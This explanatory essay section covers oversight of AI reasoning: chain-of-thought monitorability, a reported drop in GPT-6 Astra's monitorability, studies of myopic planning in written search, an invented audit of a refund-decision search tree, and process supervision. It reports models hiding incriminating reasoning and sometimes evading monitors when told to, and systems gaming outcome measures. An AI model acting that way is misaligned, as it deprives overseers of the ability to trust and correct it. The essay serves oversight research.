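Reasoning steps can be unnecessary even in models built around them. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studied small models that reason in internal vectors instead of words. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers removed all of these hidden steps. Comparable models that reasoned in words needed between 47% and 98% of their written reasoning. On arithmetic problems, where the hidden steps did matter, the researchers could recover the expected working for 65% to 93% of the correct answers. It therefore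 makes sense to test whether a step affects the answer before interpreting it. The largest model studied had about a billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

Monitorability is a more practical standard than faithfulness. OpenAI measures how far its latest models' chains of thought contain incriminating information about the models' misbehaviour, in wording quoted by *Astra is hard to monitor*. A chain of thought can pass this test without describing everything the model computed. According to a summary by Winsome Marketing, an earlier OpenAI study with 13 evaluations found that monitoring chains of thought worked much better than monitoring actions alone.

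The trend in monitorability is now unfavourable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable broadly released model, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. According to the model card, as quoted by The Stack, the decline appears at most output lengths.

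These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI deliberately pushed the model to evade its monitors. In other evaluations, OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. It also found no sign of reasoning concealed inside unrelated text. But OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. A note added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability.

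Changes in model design could make the problem worse. OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo recounts. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which can do more computation internally before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that their main concern was not so much Astra itself as the precedent it sets, because other companies may take the design further until nobody can read the reasoning. A search program built on such a model would still log a tree, but the tree would contain less of the model's reasoning.

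### When the model writes out its own search

In external search, a deep node affects the choice because the program carries its score back to the root. A reasoning model can also write out alternatives, replies and corrections in one long text that resembles tree search. No program enforces a selection rule on that text, so the model may describe a consequence five moves ahead and then choose without using it.

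Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested whether language models use the search they write in their reasoning traces. They chose four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a four-by-nine grid, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game has clear rules, psychologists already have a model of how people play it, and language models have probably seen much less of it than of chess.

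Twenty-seven models played each other, with four games per pair. Thirteen of them return only a summary of their reasoning, so an outside reviewer would have no complete text to examine. The analysis therefore covers the other 14, which produced 9,696 full traces. Most of these 14 were open models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree. A move that the player considered for itself became a branch from the root, the opponent's possible replies went below it, and so on. GPT-5 had to ignore squares that the trace mentioned only when describing the board. To check the result, a person drew the trees for 140 traces by hand. The average similarity was 0.956, where 1 means identical trees, and 75% matched exactly. GPT-5 missed more moves at greater depth, but it also added about as many wrong ones, so its trees weren't systematically too shallow.

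Models that searched more won more often. The benefit came from breadth, the number of first moves a model considered. Once the researchers accounted for breadth, depth did not help predict wins. The models' average maximum depth ranged from 1 to 3.5 moves. Earlier researchers estimated that human players search four to six moves deep, but they inferred this from the players' moves, not from anything the players wrote.

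Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each model's move from its own tree. They gave every position a score $h(s)$ based on how central the pieces were and how many twos, threes and fours in a row each side had. The value of a position combines its own score with the values of the positions below it:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \times \begin{cases}\max_{s'} V(s') & \text{on the model's turn}\\ \min_{s'} V(s') & \text{on the opponent's turn.}\end{cases}$$

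With $\gamma = 1$, only the ends of the written lines count, as in a full search. With $\gamma = 0$, the prediction is myopic and depends only on the position right after the first move. Suppose one move leads to a position worth 3, but the trace includes a reply that reduces this to −2. Another move leads to a position worth 1, which the best reply reduces to 0. A player who uses the whole tree picks the second move, while a myopic player picks the first.

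The myopic version predicted moves better for every model that had enough data. When the two versions disagreed and one was right, the myopic version was right in 1,236 cases and the full-tree version in 512. When the researchers fitted $\gamma$ to the data, it was close to zero for every model. The same kind of comparison in people had favoured the full tree.

When a model considered only a few moves, its choice was also easy to predict from those moves alone. The decisive step for these models was proposing the candidates, and a search tree can't explain why a model proposed them.

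The researchers also tested whether the reasoning of three models affected their moves. They deleted parts of the reasoning, had each model continue from the edited text, and counted how often it changed its move. The table gives the results in order.

| Text left out | From the chosen move's branch | From the largest rejected branch |
|---|---|---|
| The final decision and the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
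| The same, with first-move paragraphs put back | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, with deeper paragraphs also put back | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Removing the chosen branch from the written reasoning often changed the move, so the reasoning did affect the choice. But nearly all the effect came from the paragraphs about the first move and its immediate consequences. Restoring the deeper lookahead made almost no further difference.

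This is good evidence against treating a long line of written lookahead as the reason for a decision, but it has some gaps. A paragraph that names only the first move could still contain a verdict the model reached by looking further ahead, so restoring the paragraph would also restore the verdict. A score that counts the opponent's threes in a row also captures some lookahead, because an open three is a threat to win next turn. The study also covers only one game, and most of the trees were shallow. Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring deep lines may even be sensible if the models' predictions get less reliable with depth.

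### An audit of a small tree

A reviewer can test an external search tree directly. In an invented example, a shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. A customer ordered a kettle on 10 March, received it on 20 March and sent it back on 15 April. An agent must decide whether the shop owes her a refund. It samples ten first steps, merges the repeats, keeps the two with the highest scores, and writes one continuation of each. It then gives the answer whose last step scores highest.

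| Step | Samples | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "She ordered on 10 March, so she had until 9 April." | 5 of 10 | 0.82 | Kept |
| B: "The 30 days run from delivery on 20 March." | 2 of 10 | 0.64 | Pruned |
| C: "She sent the kettle back on 15 April." | 3 of 10 | 0.71 | Kept |
| After A: "15 April is after 9 April, so no refund is due." | 1 of 1 | 0.90 | Returned |
| After C: "That is 36 days after 10 March, so no refund is due." | 1 of 1 | 0.77 | Not returned |

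The answer is wrong because the customer had until 19 April. Both surviving branches give this answer, which could reassure someone who looks only at those branches.

Recomputing the choice shows that the program followed its rule, since A and C have the two highest first scores and 0.90 is higher than 0.77. A mismatch with the recorded result would mean that the log was incomplete, the settings differed from those recorded, or the program had a bug. B missed selection by only 0.07.

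The reviewer scores the same steps with a second evaluator, ideally one trained on different data, and compares the rankings rather than the scores because the two scales may differ. If the second evaluator gives A 0.35, B 0.88 and C 0.70, the search would have kept B under that evaluator, so the decision depended on which evaluator was used. The second evaluator may be wrong, so the reviewer should compare A and B with the shop's rules. If both evaluators had ranked the steps the same way, the decision would be less sensitive to the choice of evaluator, though the two could share an error.

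**A reviewer can reword a step without changing its meaning.** The reviewer rewrites B as "She had 30 days from 20 March, when the kettle arrived", and the original evaluator now gives it 0.79. The rewording raised the score by 0.15, twice the gap that eliminated B. If several rewordings left the score near 0.64, wording would be an unlikely cause of the low score. A steady score still wouldn't show that the evaluator checks facts, so the reviewer should also change a fact and keep the wording. If "delivery on 20 February" gets the same score, the score probably doesn't depend on the dates.

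The reviewer restores the pruned branch, B, and has the language model continue from it. The model writes that the deadline was 19 April and that a refund is due, and the evaluator scores this solution 0.93. Pruning B therefore changed the answer. If the continuation had scored 0.85, the program would have returned the wrong answer even with a wider beam, because the evaluator would have ranked the finished solutions incorrectly. If the model had made a mistake after B, the policy would also be at fault. One continuation may be a fluke, so the reviewer should sample perhaps twenty.

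In MCTS, restoring a branch changes where later passes go, so the program has to rerun from that point. If the agent is working on a live website, the page may have changed by then. Written-out search has no selection rule to recompute. The closest equivalent is the test Chen and colleagues used, in which they deleted a paragraph, let the model continue, and checked whether the decision changed.

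### Process supervision as an aid to oversight

The case for using step scores in oversight is older than most of these systems. Ought's 2022 essay *The spectrum*, better known as *Supervise process, not outcomes*, contrasts trusting a system because its results have been good with trusting it because we understand each part of the work and why the parts fit together. For example, nobody had watched the James Webb Space Telescope unfold in space before, but engineers expected it to unfold correctly because they trusted the plan and the modules.

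Ought, which built the research assistant Elicit, gives two arguments for supervising the process. First, some decisions, such as policies with effects decades away, don't produce results in time to learn from. Second, a system trained on results will eventually find ways to make them look good, for example by interfering with the measurement. If people approve each step because the step itself makes sense, the system has no distant result to fake. In the kettle example, a person who knows the returns policy can reject step A in seconds, without waiting for the customer to complain.

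This argument supports only some process reward models. It fits a PRM trained on human judgements of steps fairly well, but not one trained on rollouts, because rollout labels come from final answers and so amount to outcome supervision in the form of step scores. Even a PRM trained on human labels is a neural network fitted to data, and Ought concedes that neural networks always involve some optimisation for results. A search that maximises the PRM's score also treats that score as a result, and can exploit its errors.

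Ought gives MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, as an example of a misleading structure. MuZero learns to play without receiving the rules, and one of its networks appears to predict the next position, as a world model would. But DeepMind trained all the parts together to choose good moves, so the predicted "positions" need not correspond to anything on a board. Ought expects that whenever developers tune the parts of a readable system to improve one overall measure, performance will rise but the parts will gradually stop doing what their names suggest. Training a policy and a PRM together on final answers could similarly cause written steps to stop meaning what they appear to mean.

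A counter-argument posted with the forum copy of Ought's essay is that people have limited time for supervision and might do better to spend it specifying the desired result more carefully than designing and improving complicated processes. This argument is more convincing for code with good tests than for a refund decision, where the shop can write down its returns policy but can't easily measure every consequence of a reply.

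Checking steps also doesn't catch omissions. Every sentence in an argument can be true and the decision still bad, because the argument leaves out the fact that matters. Step C in the kettle example is true, and so is the statement that 15 April is 36 days after 10 March.

The amount of text also makes oversight difficult. A beam search that keeps four partial solutions, tries six next steps from each and runs for ten rounds scores about 240 steps. At half a minute per step, a person needs two hours to read the tree behind one answer. Reading only the ten steps of the returned solution and the best rejected alternative to each takes ten minutes. That covers the close decisions, but not a good step that the evaluator scored very low. If the remaining 220 steps include five such steps, a random sample of 20 has only a 38% chance of containing at least one.

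Another language model could read the whole tree and pick out steps for a person to check. Its reading would need checking too, especially for large trees. When GPT-5 extracted the four-in-a-row trees, its biggest disagreements with the human annotator were on the longest traces.
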